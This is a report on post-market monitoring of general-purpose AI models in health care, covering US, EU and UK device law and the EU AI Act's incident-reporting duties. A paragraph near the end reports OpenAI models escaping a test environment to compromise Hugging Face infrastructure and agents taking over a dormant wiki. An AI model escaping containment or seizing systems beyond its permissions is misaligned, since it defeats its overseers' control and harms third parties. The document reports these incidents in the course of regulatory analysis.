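# Who should monitor general-purpose AI models used in health care after release

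## How general-purpose models reach patients, and what monitoring means

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is one that can do many different tasks and was not built for one medical use. These models now answer patients' questions, draft doctors' notes and run inside medical products. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of American adults conducted in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

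Monitoring after release means checking how a model performs once people depend on it, reporting any harm, and fixing faults. For a pacemaker or a blood test, most of that work falls to the maker, because one company designs the product, states what it is for, and sells it. With a general-purpose model, however, one company trains the model, another may build a product on it, and a hospital may turn that product on for use. The person who acts on the answer may deal with these organizations only through a chat window.

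### From developer to patient

At the top of the chain stands the model developer, the company that trains the model and updates it. It usually sells access over the internet: a customer's software sends in text, images or sound, and the model's output comes back. The customer is often a product maker, a company that builds a health product on the model and sells it. The product maker writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to medical references or patient data, filters what comes out and designs the screen. If the product is a medical device, the law calls this company the manufacturer. (Where the difference between developer and product maker does not matter, "vendor" covers both.)

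A hospital, clinic or insurer, called the deployer, then puts the system to use. It decides which staff can use the system and which records the system can access. A clinician reads the output and accepts, edits or ignores it, and that decision affects the patient's care.

Few products involve every link. OpenAI, for example, is both the developer and the product maker of ChatGPT's health feature, which reaches people without a deployer or clinician in between. When the links belong to different companies, information passes poorly between them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that a product maker that uses another company's model may not know how the model was trained or tested, what its limits are or when it changes. The developer, in turn, may see the text of a request but never learn what happened to the patient.

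### Four routes and one wrong dose

Suppose a woman has type 2 diabetes, and her doctor has set her long-acting insulin at 14 units a night. A large overdose of insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause seizures, coma or death. Suppose also that four different tools use the same general-purpose model, and that she ends up with a wrong dose through each of them.

A patient might use a general-purpose model inside an authorised medical device. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, cleared a prescription app called UpDoc for adults with type 2 diabetes. The doctor enters a starting dose, a maximum dose, blood sugar targets and a rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and the app tells them what dose to inject. The company describes UpDoc as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing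 large language models (general-purpose models that work on text). But *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, an account by the law firm Steptoe, says that the language model only handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm computes the dose.

So in a design like UpDoc's, the model cannot choose a dose of 40 units itself, but it can get an input wrong. If the patient reads out "one fifteen" and the app logs 150, the algorithm could work correctly and still raise a dose that should have stayed the same. This error is hypothetical, but the clearance documents from FDA (2025) describe real safeguards: a limit on how far any one recommendation can move the dose, and a lock that stops dosing and sends the patient for medical attention if she reports a symptom that her plan does not cover. Her dose would more likely rise gradually over several nights than all at once. Devices of this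 kind are still unusual. MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, and that most contain no generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

The model may also be part of a hospital tool that the law does not class as a medical device. The common case is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A doctor may say "fourteen", sign a draft that reads "40" at the end of a long clinic, and leave the next prescriber to copy the wrong number. An invented detail that nobody edits out can also pass from note to note until its origin is lost. Companies have sold many such tools without device approval. In *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) concluded that a scribe does not meet the definition of a medical device in the United States,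 but probably does in the United Kingdom and possibly does in the European Union. They are uneasy about the American answer because a model has to interpret clinical data to write a summary, and the summary may sway whoever reads it next.

A clinician may use a chatbot on their own initiative. For example, a woman is admitted to hospital at night, and a junior doctor who is unsure how to convert her usual insulin to the brand the ward stocks asks a chatbot on their phone. It answers 40 units, and the doctor prescribes that dose. The hospital never bought the tool and may not know that anyone used it. The prescription looks like any other in her record. The developer has a record of the conversation but cannot tell from it whether a patient received the dose.

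The patient may also ask the chatbot herself. ChatGPT's health feature lets American users connect their medical records so that its answers can take account of their medications and lab results. OpenAI says the feature is meant to support professional care, not replace it. It advises users to check important details against the original source because connected records can be out of date and may still list a drug the person has stopped taking. Her records could likewise still show an old prescription for 40 units after her doctor had cut the dose to 14. If she asked what to take tonight, the chatbot could give her the old dose, and no one else would check it before she injected it.

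Real products do not always follow just one of these routes. MedTech Dive reported that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that the company said needed no FDA submission before launch. Ong and colleagues also criticize developers who offer health apps to the public that meet the legal criteria for a medical device in both Europe and the United States but have no approval in either. Patients may reasonably believe that such an app is a medical device.

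### What monitoring consists of

Post-market surveillance is device regulators' term for the planned collection and analysis of data on a product's safety and performance once it is in use. Vigilance is the part of this that consists of reporting serious incidents to an authority. A serious incident is, roughly, an event that led or could have led to death or serious harm to health, though each law has its own wording.

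Monitoring starts with logs of the model's inputs, version and outputs, and of what the user did with those outputs. Without them, nobody can establish afterwards whether the figure of 40 came from the model, a bad microphone or a tired doctor. Clinicians can review a sample of the logged inputs and outputs and mark the errors. Someone can also test the model at intervals, and after every change, on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Repeating the test is meant to catch drift, a change in performance over time because the users, the inputs or the system itself have changed. An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 includes repeated benchmark tests, clinician review of samples and drift monitoring among its options, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

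All of that concerns what the system produces. Tracking outcomes means checking what happens to patients, for example whether more people have been arriving in emergency departments with low blood sugar since their clinic adopted a scribe. That requires access to health records and a group of similar patients for comparison. Complaints are much easier to gather, but they depend on somebody suspecting the tool. Ong and colleagues expect systems that rely on clinicians volunteering reports to miss cases and pick up signals late. They also doubt that software can do much of the reviewing, because long free-text answers need human judges, and they expect a thorough programme to be expensive.

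These methods are poor substitutes for one another. In the example of the device that misheard a blood sugar reading, repeated tests of the dosing algorithm would all pass, because the algorithm is fine. A reviewer who read only the written log would see a reading of 150 and a sensible response to it. The reviewer would find the mistake only by comparing the log with the recording of the patient's voice or with the glucose meter.

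Finding a fault still leaves the jobs of telling the people who need to know and correcting it. It helps to separate the duties to watch, report and fix, because different parties may hold them. With an authorised device, the law gives the manufacturer a large share of all three. UpDoc's clearance letter, for instance, lists adverse event reporting and corrective action among the company's obligations. The duties are harder to assign for the scribe. A hospital pharmacist may be the one who notices the 40, but if the scribe is not a device, device law may oblige nobody to report it. The product maker can rewrite its instructions to the model or add a check on doses, but only the model developer can train away a weakness in the model itself. A hospital with a duty to fix that weakness could do little except switch the scribe off.

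### Why a fixed purpose fits these models badly

A product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states, largely determines whether device law applies and what the maker must prove (the American term is "intended use"). This works well for a product like d-Nav, the older insulin calculator to which the FDA compared UpDoc. d-Nav calculates a dose from glucose readings, so its maker can list the plausible inputs, test them, and later check whether the device still works as labeled.

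General-purpose models depart from that pattern in several ways, which are largely the subject of the FDA's August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is a request for comments and stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. A patient can type anything, leave out the fact that matters, or ask two things at once. Existing test methods assume "bounded inputs and fixed outputs", a phrase Eglovitch (2026) quotes from the paper in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Ong and colleagues note that a language model can also answer identical requests differently, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A correct insulin answer on the day of the test is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

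In an upstream update, the developer changes the underlying model, which alters every product built on it. Ong and colleagues list the effect of such version changes among the unknowns of regulation. In its discussion paper, the FDA leaves device makers to evaluate the finished device and not the foundation model under it, and asks how they can detect and respond to outside updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The public record may reveal little about such updates, as the case of UpDoc shows. The FDA approved a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc, which is a list of changes the company may make later without a new application. The list appears in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* and ranges from new insulin products to Spanish and Mandarin screens. It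 does not include replacing the language model, and the summary never mentions a language model, referring to the component only as a "Conversation Service".

Uses that the maker never stated pose the greatest difficulty. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines this problem under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. In the usual procedure, which the paper calls "forward-walking", the manufacturer states the intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, estimates and reduces the resulting risks, and then monitors the device against that same statement. Each step depends on the one before, so a vague purpose undermines every later step.

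The test case is an imaginary language model that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. Its stated purpose covers patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms and excludes emergencies. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks about cancer. Another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, and it does so. The software hasn't changed, but its purpose in practice has widened from suspected lung cancer to any lung disease, a use the manufacturer hasn't tested.

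Risk estimates then go wrong too. Device makers normally weigh how likely a harm is against how severe it would be. But nobody has a good estimate of how likely a model is to invent a symptom that is not in the patient's notes, so the maker has to rank that error by severity alone. Assuming the worst case makes the whole product look unacceptable, while assuming a mild one understates the danger. Further training helps mainly with plain falsehoods, but in the lung example the model describes pneumonia correctly and errs in attributing it to this patient. Monitoring is also difficult because surveillance designed around malfunctions is poorly suited to a tool that fabricates as part of its normal operation.

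Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers work backward, beginning with what a model can do in a given language task, such as answering questions, and working out which uses would arise from that. A maker would then test which questions the tool can safely handle and in what wording, record the risks that remain after each safeguard, and monitor in real time for misuse and for errors that appear only at scale. It would base the statement of purpose on this work and revise it as evidence arrived.

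The argument is persuasive about purpose but less so about change. It relies on one hypothetical device and no data from actual use. It also treats a model's response to an unusual prompt as a kind of learning during use, but in most products a prompt changes only the answer, and the model stays the same until the developer releases a new version. UpDoc is a partial counterexample, since a product maker can hold a general-purpose model to a narrow purpose by letting it collect the numbers but not set the dose. The difficulty is greatest when the model writes the clinical content itself, as the scribe and the chatbot do. Onitiu and colleagues address only companies that adapt a model to a medical purpose. They concede that their method needs better documentation from upstream developers, but they leave those developers' role to future research.

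## What medical device law requires after a product is sold

The manufacturer's duties after release, and the deadlines for many of them, apply only to products that count as medical devices. A general-purpose model may not count as one even if doctors and patients use it for medicine every day, and its developer then has none of these duties.

### Which products count

In the United States, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can infer that intention from how the maker labels, advertises and sells the product. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has a similar definition, and its introductory text adds that software for general purposes is not a device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. The same model can therefore be an unregulated chatbot when its developer offers it to the public and part of a device when a company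 builds a dosing app on it.

American law then takes some software back out. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded administrative software and much of the software that stores patient records. It also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient's care. Such software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from sensors.
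- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or carer.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. In its 2022 guidance, it expected excluded software to offer a list of options, so it treated a tool that gave one specific answer as a device. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Such software may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change its policy without an act of Congress.

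A company might sell hospitals a tool that converts a patient's usual insulin dose to the brand the ward stocks. If the tool shows the guideline and the arithmetic, it has a fair chance of staying outside device law. The same tool would fail the third condition if it were offered to patients. The fourth condition is hard for any language model to meet, because a model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer. A doctor who checks the model's explanation for a dose of 40 units may therefore not be checking how the model arrived at that number. The FDA also doubts that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation when the decision is urgent. None of this applies to a chatbot that a junior doctor uses on their phone, as long as the developer has not offered it for a medical purpose.

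Britain has no matching exclusion in statute, so a great deal depends on how a maker describes its product's purpose. In February 2026 the device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop on this question as part of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulation on real AI products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views, not the agency's policy. They identified verbs that tend to imply a medical purpose, such as "diagnose", "assess", "screen" and "prescribe", along with names of disorders and outputs containing instructions to change a dose. They also agreed that no single word is decisive. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but participants felt it could be medical advice for a patient on obesity medication.

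The workshop covered two products. TORTUS is an AI scribe that its maker has declared a Class I device, the lowest risk class, but it is hard to say when its note-taking becomes decision support. Nu is a health coach built on a language model. Its owner, the digital health provider Numan, currently positions it as a wellness tool but plans to have it explain users' blood test results. Participants thought Nu would approach the boundary between a wellness tool and a medical device once it interpreted a person's own results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

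Participants also distinguished between "You have this disease", which they thought would probably make a product a device, and "You may have this disease", which they thought leaves the decision to the user. This distinction seems weak for chatbots. Language models hedge readily, so a developer could easily keep to the second wording, but a frightened patient might act on either sentence. The distinction also fits poorly with the rules for sorting devices into risk classes. According to the same MHRA report, even an indicative diagnosis may count as "direct diagnosis" if the user is a lay person.

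The participants were firmer about disclaimers. They considered a line such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient, and wanted a product's actual function and risks to determine whether it counts as a device. That test would probably cover more chatbots than one based on the maker's claims. They also thought a maker that restricts its product to safe uses may lose users to general-purpose models without such limits, so they said unregulated models should stop giving medical advice. For products that fall just short of being devices, they suggested a "Disqualification Statement" in which the maker explains why its product is not a device and how it keeps the product from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce these statements. British device law currently requires no post-market surveillance of products that are not devices.

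### United States: reports after the event

American reporting rules for devices are in Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), and FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains who must report what. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same limit applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The limit drops to five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports on that kind of event. Since 2018, some manufacturers have been able to report malfunctions in quarterly summaries.

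"May have caused or contributed" is an easy standard to meet, and Part 803 counts user error and poor labeling as possible contributions. "Malfunction" is harder to apply to a language model. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or perform as intended, and the specifications include the claims on the label. A dosing app that logs 150 when the patient said 115 has plainly malfunctioned. If a product is labeled only as producing draft text for a doctor to check, its maker could argue that a wrong draft is within specification.

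Importers also have 30 calendar days to report deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and malfunctions to the manufacturer only.

Part 803 places a narrower duty on "device user facilities", meaning hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient surgery centers and other outpatient treatment or diagnostic facilities. Within ten working days, they must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about any death they suspect a device helped to cause. They report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who the manufacturer is. Each facility also sends the FDA a summary of the previous year's reports by January 1. Facilities may report malfunctions but do not have to. For example, if a nurse catches a wrong dose from a device before anyone injects it, the hospital need not report it. The manufacturer must report that near miss, but only once it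 learns of it.

Physicians' offices are not user facilities and have no duty to report. This leaves a sizeable gap for an insulin app like UpDoc, which a doctor may prescribe from an office and the patient uses at home. Individual clinicians and patients can report to the FDA through its MedWatch program, but Part 803 does not require them to.

Much of the American system therefore depends on somebody noticing a problem and telling the manufacturer. The FDA's quality system rules, which since February 2026 have incorporated the international device standard ISO 13485, partly make up for this by requiring manufacturers to gather feedback, evaluate complaints, look for causes and correct them. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in a device's safety or performance, among other qualities. A patient who types "last night's dose nearly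 made me pass out" into her dosing app would seem to have made one. The company would then need a way to get the message from the language model to a person who evaluates complaints. A separate rule gives a manufacturer ten working days to tell the FDA after it starts correcting or recalling a device to reduce a risk to health.

The quality rules do not bind a model developer that makes only a component of a finished device, although the FDA encourages component makers to follow them. Instead, the device manufacturer must vet its suppliers. ISO 13485 also calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that a supplier will give notice before making important changes. A developer that rents out a general-purpose model therefore owes the product maker whatever notice their contract requires.

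The FDA can also order a manufacturer to go looking for harm. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows it to require a surveillance study of a moderate-risk or high-risk device if one of these applies:

- Failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.
- The FDA expects significant use in children.
- The device stays in the body for more than a year.
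- The device supports or sustains life outside a user facility.

A device that sets insulin doses could meet the first of these. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and start the study within 15 months. The FDA can generally require up to 36 months of surveillance, or longer for devices used in children. Section 522 is the closest American law comes to requiring active monitoring of a device like UpDoc, but it applies only when the FDA chooses to use it. A language model may also go through several versions before a study begins.

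A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA for any change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the same act has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan instead. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The law also lets the FDA require that a plan provide for notice if the device does not work as intended after a change. Such plans suit improvements that the manufacturer designs itself. When a device relies on another developer's AI model, that developer decides when to update the model, so a plan can cover an update only if the manufacturer learns of it early enough to run the tests.

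### European Union: surveillance as a standing duty

In Europe, manufacturers have to look for problems whether or not anyone complains. Article 83 of the Medical Devices Regulation requires every manufacturer to run a surveillance system that actively and systematically gathers data on a device throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the device's risk. Article 84 requires a written plan that names the data sources, explains how the company will investigate complaints, and sets indicators and thresholds for deciding when the balance of benefit and risk has shifted. For a dosing app, one sensible indicator would be how often patients correct a reading the app misheard.

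The manufacturer must then report what it finds. Article 85 requires makers of Class I devices to write a surveillance report and update it when necessary. Article 86 requires a periodic safety update report for the higher classes, updated at least every two years for Class IIa and at least every year for Classes IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default, Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin tool could therefore be in Class IIb or III.

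Article 87 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, including near misses. A manufacturer must report immediately once it establishes, or reasonably suspects, a link to its device. The deadline is two days for a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days for any other serious incident. The manufacturer can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. If it is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it must report it anyway.

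Article 89 then requires the manufacturer to investigate. Until it has told the authority, the manufacturer must not alter the device in a way that might affect later work on the cause. This rule could be hard to follow when the manufacturer rents a model that runs on a developer's servers, because a routine update could remove the version that made the error. Article 89 binds the manufacturer but not the developer, so the manufacturer would need a contract that requires the developer to preserve old versions.

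Less serious incidents come under Article 88, on trend reporting. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of such incidents if it could upset the balance of benefit and risk. Language models may make many small errors that each look trivial, but Article 88 applies only if these become more frequent or more severe. If a model invents a detail in one note in every hundred from its first day on the market, and the rate never rises, Article 88 is not triggered. The errors should appear in the periodic safety report instead, provided someone is counting them.

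Under Articles 90 to 92, authorities monitor the incoming data for patterns, the Commission may set detailed procedures, and reports go through an electronic system. Hospitals are largely absent from these articles. The regulation requires member states to encourage health professionals, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents, but national law determines whether they must. Germany, for example, obliges professional users to report.

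A notified body, an independent organization that certifies all but the lowest-risk devices, oversees the manufacturer. It audits the company at least once a year and visits unannounced at least once every five years. It also reviews the safety reports for Class III and implantable devices and approves substantial changes in advance. It examines the manufacturer's monitoring but does not normally monitor patients itself.

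### Great Britain: close to the EU, for now

New surveillance rules took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. According to *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a background paper for a government call for evidence, manufacturers must have a surveillance system and plan, report and investigate incidents, take corrective action, notify affected customers, report trends, and produce a safety report whose form depends on the risk class. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are two, ten and 15 days, the same as in the EU. Northern Ireland follows EU device law directly.

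The systems differ more in how they classify software. In Great Britain, the maker of a low-risk (Class I) device declares for itself that the device meets the rules, and an independent Approved Body assesses only medium-risk and high-risk devices. The TORTUS scribe entered the market by self-declaration, so no outside body certified it before sale, but its maker still has to carry out surveillance and report serious incidents. Class I registration is not a mark of quality, but some participants in the MHRA workshop worried that companies use it as one.

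### The European reform

In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out to simplify device law, including several duties after sale. It would extend the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 30. The two-day and ten-day deadlines would stay, so manufacturers would have to report deaths as quickly as they do now. Reports of near misses could arrive later. For example, if a nurse stopped a device's wrong insulin dose in time, the manufacturer would have up to 30 days after learning of it to file a report, although the instruction to report immediately would remain.

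Manufacturers would update safety reports less often. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that class IIb and III devices now need an update at least annually. They would instead need one in the first year after certification and one every two years after that, or sooner if the balance of benefit and risk changed significantly. Class IIa devices would need an update only when necessary. Notified bodies could also audit every two years if there were no safety issues, and make unannounced visits only for cause. Two years is a long gap for a device whose underlying model changes several times a year, and much would depend on whether manufacturers treated an update to that model as a significant change.

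The proposal would also introduce predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers would agree with notified bodies, into EU device law. Manufacturers would have 30 days to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The proposal would limit how far the EU's AI Act applies to devices. The European Commission expects some software to move to a lower risk class, but Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would remain in Class IIa or above.

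The Commission estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, so the effect on patient safety is harder to judge. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records general support for the changes to surveillance and incident reporting, but several member states were wary of the cumulative effect of so many simplifications.

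The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their joint position on 8 December 2026. That day, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would create safety gaps. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organizations, some of which are notified bodies, so its members would lose work under the reform, but the warning could still be right. In June, Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, after which it must agree a final text with the member states. The 15-day limit applies until that text takes effect.

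### Main duties and deadlines in force

| Place | Duty | Holder | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days; 5 working days for urgent or FDA-designated events |
| US | Report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and manufacturer; dangerous malfunctions to the manufacturer only | Importer | 30 calendar days |
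| US | Report deaths to the FDA and manufacturer; serious injuries normally to the manufacturer only | Hospital or other user facility | 10 working days, plus a yearly summary by January 1 |
| US | Report device problems | Physicians' offices and individual clinicians | None; voluntary |
| US | Carry out a section 522 study | Manufacturer, if the FDA orders it | Plan in 30 days; start within 15 months |
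| EU and Great Britain | Report serious incidents | Manufacturer | 2, 10 or 15 days, by severity |
| EU | Update the periodic safety report | Manufacturer | Yearly for Classes IIb and III; every two years for Class IIa |
| EU | Report rising trends in less serious incidents | Manufacturer | No fixed number of days |
| EU | Audit the manufacturer | Notified body | At least yearly |

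## What AI laws require after a general-purpose model is released

Unlike medical device law, the EU's AI Act binds companies that train general-purpose models even if they sell no devices. Its rules have been taking effect in stages since 2025. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems, the finished products that people use. Most duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that puts the model or system on the market under its own name. A model's provider is its developer, while a system's provider is usually the product maker. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these duties and postponed many of the duties for systems.

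### The model developer's duties

Much of Article 53 concerns the documentation that developers of general-purpose models on the EU market must provide. They must describe each model's design and testing for the authorities. They must also give product makers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and keep that information current. A company that builds a dosing app on someone else's model is therefore legally entitled to some information it would otherwise have to negotiate for. But Article 53 does not require developers to monitor a model's performance after release or to report harm.

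Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep track of serious incidents, but only for models "with systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the leading models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini almost certainly exceed. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also test the models, reduce systemic risks and guard against theft. A small model adapted to write clinical notes could fall below the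 threshold, and its developer would then have to provide only documentation.

The Act leaves the detail to a code of practice. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers only models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer that does not sign must satisfy Article 55 by other means.

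Under Measure 3.5 of the code, developers agree to gather information after release on what their models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving logs and searches of public forums. Developers must also give independent evaluators access to their models. A developer that runs its own product must monitor the model inside it too, so OpenAI would have to include ChatGPT's health feature. OpenAI has no such duty to monitor another company's scribe, and would depend heavily on what that company chose to share with it.

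The purpose of all this monitoring is to find out whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable, and whether the developer needs to update the risk report it files with the AI Office. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

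Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. Bad medical advice arguably belongs here, because the code lists a tendency to hallucinate, unreliable performance and a large number of users as possible sources of systemic risk, and many people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a weaker model can also get an insulin dose wrong, and is probably more likely to. A developer could therefore reasonably conclude that wrong doses are a quality problem outside Measure 3.5.

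Commitment 9 of the code, on serious incidents, is wider. Signatories agree to search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for harm involving their models, and to tell product makers and users how to report such harm. The developer's first report must describe the harm, the victim, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. It keeps its records for at least five years. The developer does not have to report near misses separately, but it must consider them when it reassesses risk and include any related pattern of them when it reports an actual incident.

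The best-known reports so far do not involve patients. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the event was reportable but that similar future events may not be. OpenAI also filed a report after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the law required this report, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under.

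Hennis suggests that OpenAI had reasons to report anyway. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more. A developer may be less open about a patient whose family could sue. The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it first has to learn of the incident. By late November it was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

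### Duties on product makers and hospitals

The Act's monitoring duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the device. This usually means Class IIa and above. A separate list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients and pricing health insurance. A chatbot for general use is in neither group. Nor is an AI scribe that falls outside device law, or one that its maker can self-certify as a Class I device.

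Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data may come from hospitals and other deployers. This closely resembles the surveillance that device law already requires, and a device maker may combine the two in one plan. But under Article 72, the provider has to check whether the system still meets the AI Act's own requirements, which include accuracy, human oversight and the quality of training data.

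Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Its deadlines largely match those in the code of practice, and both sets run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident or of its model's part in it.

| Type of harm | Code of practice: model developer to AI Office | Article 73: provider of a high-risk system to national authority |
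|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days; 2 days for a "widespread infringement" |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

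Article 73(10) of the AI Act requires medical device makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because they already report deaths and injuries under device law. If a dosing app mishears a patient and she has a seizure, the manufacturer reports the seizure as a device incident. If the app regularly mishears people with foreign accents, and they get worse doses as a result, the manufacturer may also have to report discrimination under the AI Act. A manufacturer could easily miss this pattern by reviewing complaints one at a time, so it would need to compare error rates between groups of patients.

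Article 26 gives deployers duties that EU device law mostly leaves to national governments. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the instructions for use and assign trained, competent people to oversee the system
- monitor how the system works and pass relevant information to the provider
- stop using the system, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed
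- tell the provider immediately about any serious incident, and then the authorities
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months

The third of these duties gives a hospital grounds to act before anyone is hurt. All five apply only if the system is high-risk. A hospital has none of these duties for its staff's use of a general chatbot, no matter how many doctors rely on it. A patient who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

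Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company or hospital becomes the provider of a system somebody else made if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a clinic chain instructs a general chatbot to recommend insulin doses and offers it to patients. If device law would require an outside assessment of the resulting product, the chain takes on the provider's duties, including monitoring and incident reporting.

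The chain would then need help from the chatbot's original provider. Under the amended Article 25, that provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It is exempt from these duties if it has clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One line in the terms of use may be enough, and the chain would then have to perform its own duties without the information it needs.

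Companies that buy a model for use inside a device are in a better position. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The original maker's opt-out does not apply here. The article does not mention notice of updates to the model, but a device maker could argue that it needs such notice to comply with Article 72. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of both rules punishable by a fine.

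### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

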